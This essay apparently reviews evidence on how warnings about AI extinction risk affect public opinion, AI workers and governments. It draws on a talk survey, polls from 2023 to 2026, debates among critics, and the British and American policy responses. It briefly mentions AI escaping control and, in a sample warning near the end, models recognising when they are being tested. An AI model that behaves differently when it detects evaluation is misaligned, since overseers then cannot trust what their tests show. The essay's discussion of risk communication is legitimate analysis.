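The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. An evening event on the subject can shift views more, at least among newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after, and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

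About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI development goes largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 10 self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. After about an hour, newcomers had also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

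The study has no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it. People who have just heard a speaker argue for something may feel they ought to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. But the pattern fits Field's finding that a short warning hardly changed the opinions of AI researchers. People seem easiest to persuade when an argument is new to them, whether it is good or bad.

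Opinion polls are better evidence of the effect of years of warnings. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question that November and in two later polls (YouGov, 2025). Three polls from 2026 used different questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of registered voters. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) covers a poll for *Politico*, taken within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

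| Date | What respondents agreed with | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | The same | 43% | YouGov |
| March 2025 | The same | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | The same | 43% | YouGov |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
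| September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

In the two years after April 2023, hundreds of scientists signed the extinction statement and governments held several summits, but the public became no more worried about extinction. Since then, concern has risen mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had heard the warnings, so the warnings alone cannot explain the difference. President Trump's support for the AI industry may have made liberals more suspicious of it and reassured conservatives.

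Much of the jump from 27% to 73% in the last rows must come from differences between the questions rather than from the September warnings, since it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" that something could happen than to call it likely. When Quinnipiac repeated a question from March on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the answers had hardly changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, does report rising concern. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) had already found growing concern in June, before the break-ins and Coxon's resignation.

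Fear of extinction also has little influence on what voters care about. In the poll that Jain reports, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even among people who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten did. Either many of them don't really believe the answer they gave, or they think nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, showed some of both when Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed him for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up the film *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

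When pollsters ask about policy, more people favor restrictions on AI than oppose them. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. But this support may have little to do with fear of machines escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

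### Fear among the people who build AI

Several employees of AI companies have said that they or their colleagues are scared. Nobody seems to have surveyed staff to find out how common or severe this fear is, or whether it affects their health. Constantin reports that Yann LeCun blames it for poor decisions by effective altruists inside the laboratories. He may be right in some cases, but fear might also make engineers more careful, for example when checking a sandbox.

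The public warnings probably did not cause most of this fear, because Coxon had heard it in private before he posted anything. His resignation seems to have made it easier for others to speak. That benefits anyone who wants insiders to report what they know, even if the insiders are wrong about extinction.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

The 2023 extinction statement placed AI, an unfamiliar danger, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, two familiar ones that Americans already took seriously. When respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 26% a pandemic. In April 2023, YouGov had found that at least four other possible causes concerned more people than AI did.

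It may also make people more willing to agree. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, far more than the 43–46% who told YouGov that year that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. But people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding sentence, and someone can support a precaution without being worried. In Britain, after six years of tracking, YouGov (2023) found a sudden ten-point rise in the share who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. Both the statement and ChatGPT had recently been in the news, so either may have contributed to the rise.

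Researchers could isolate the effect by showing one random group the whole statement and another group the same sentence without the comparison. No published experiment seems to have done this. The nearest evidence is on other subjects and is mixed. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report that called crime in a city either a "beast" or a "virus". Readers of the "beast" version were more likely to propose stronger policing, and readers of the "virus" version were more likely to propose social reform. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four similar experiments in 2014 and did not find this effect.

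If comparisons do steer people, comparing AI to nuclear war steers them towards different policies than comparing it to pandemics. Nuclear war suggests treaties and inspectors, which work partly because enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, but anyone with an AI model's weights can copy them in minutes. Pandemics suggest early detection and stronger defences, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. Both comparisons can also hide a difference in evidence, because pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed many people and runaway AI has not. The statement claims only that the risks deserve similar priority, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean they are equally well established.

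### Do the warnings help the companies or hurt them?

Gary Marcus argues that talk of doom has enriched the leading AI companies and concentrated power in their hands. LeCun is just as scornful of the warnings but thinks they are terrible marketing. Both could be right about different audiences, such as investors and customers, but nobody has measured whether the companies have gained or lost overall.

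Marcus's claim is strongest for the years before the companies had products. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had interested many people in building human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared what Google might build. If Altman is right, the pessimists helped create the race they now want to stop. Since 2022, though, revenue and rapid technical progress have given investors plenty of other reasons to invest.

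In LeCun's favour, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, though they may have had other reasons, such as worries about jobs. About half of the respondents in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. So people can think an executive's warning is sincere and still not trust the executive.

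Other critics also contradict one another. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors fear that extinction talk draws regulators away from what companies are doing now, while David Sacks blames the same talk for a frenzy of regulation. Both complaints can be right only if the warnings lead to many rules that fail to address what companies are doing now.

In an open letter to Scott Alexander, Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but suggests that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He had argued for a similar view in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, on the grounds that people have a limited supply of worry, that those who believe humanity is doomed may stop trying to save it, and that false alarms can themselves cause disasters.

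Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the first of these, at least for AI, because their participants became more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about any of the other AI risks they were asked about. The second is more plausible, as Theusch's remark suggests. But in 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples in studies of frightening messages and found that the messages usually changed people's attitudes and behaviour as intended. The messages worked better when they also told people what to do, and the researchers found no conditions in which they backfired. Most of these studies were about health, where a person can respond by giving up smoking or getting a vaccine, but few people can do anything comparable about AI.

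Pinker's last reason is the most serious. His example was the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviets led in nuclear missiles, which helped to set off an American build-up around 1960. A government that hears that superintelligence could overpower everyone may decide to build it first. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has opposed slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. He dismisses the talk of extinction, so the warnings are probably not why he holds this view, but they could lead a leader who believed them to the same view.

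Failed predictions might also make people ignore later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States that had recently had more false alarms. Warnings about AI are especially prone to this problem because, even if the chance of catastrophe within ten years really is 10%, there is a 90% chance that none will occur and the forecasters will seem wrong. Warnings that help prevent a disaster can also seem wrong afterward. Programmers spent years fixing the year 2000 computer bug, and when little went wrong that New Year, many people concluded that it had never been a danger.

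### Two governments respond

Britain's response in 2023 is the best evidence that the warnings can influence governments. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. The extinction statement came out six days later. On 7 June Sunak announced the summit, which was held at Bletchley Park in November. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had called such talk fearmongering, notes that by then the question had also reached the White House and the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the Parliament.

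This shows that the warnings reached people in power, who repeated them. ChatGPT would probably have led to some international meeting on AI anyway. But the British summit's focus on the most advanced models, and Britain's decision to set up an institute to test them for dangerous abilities, are hard to explain unless the warnings had some influence. The company heads' private remarks may have mattered more than the public statement. The influence had limits, since the summit produced a declaration but no binding rules. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

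In the United States, the warnings were louder in 2026, but neither they nor public disapproval produced a binding rule. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and within days Amodei had called for a slowdown, with support from Altman and Musk, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. By 16 September, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Trump rejected a slowdown and instead signed a voluntary accord with the companies. In late September, two-thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

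Coxon's resignation seems to have affected when this happened more than why. The July break-in at Hugging Face had already given Amodei a reason to slow down, but the demands reached the White House only after Coxon's posts had spread worldwide. Ball, who finds it odd that a junior researcher could start such a debate, suggests that the posts were a final straw for people already uneasy about AI. A different event might have had the same effect a few weeks later.

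### What a proportionate warning would say

When critics complain about alarm, pessimists reply that people should be alarmed if the danger is real, and that a calm warning would mislead them. This is right, but how alarmed people should be depends on the size of the danger.

If Evan Hubinger's figure of 10% within ten years is correct, the risk is about 1% a year, roughly the chance that a 60-year-old American will die of any cause within a year. A healthy 25-year-old who believed it would have good reason to be frightened. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, less than half the yearly risk of dying on American roads. Most people wear a seat belt because of that risk but don't lose sleep over it. A government should be more concerned than an individual at either figure, because everybody would die at once and nobody would be left to recover.

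So a warning that leaves out the probability leaves out what people most need in order to respond sensibly. They also need to know what would happen and by when, where the number comes from, and how much other informed people disagree. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone within about four years. A more proportionate version might have read:

> Some of my colleagues and I think AI could kill everyone within about ten years. One of them puts the chance above 10%, but this is a judgement, since nobody can calculate it. Many experts think the chance is far lower. I have seen models recognise when they are being tested, but I have not seen one try to take over. I want independent inspectors in every leading laboratory.

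Hardly anyone would have shared this longer version with a friend, and it would never have drawn 169 million views. That is a serious drawback, because a warning nobody hears is useless. But the longer version would still be accurate in 2036 if nothing had happened, and a frightened reader would learn from it what to ask a legislator for. Reassurances should meet the same standard. When LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, listeners should ask him for a number too, and what would change it.
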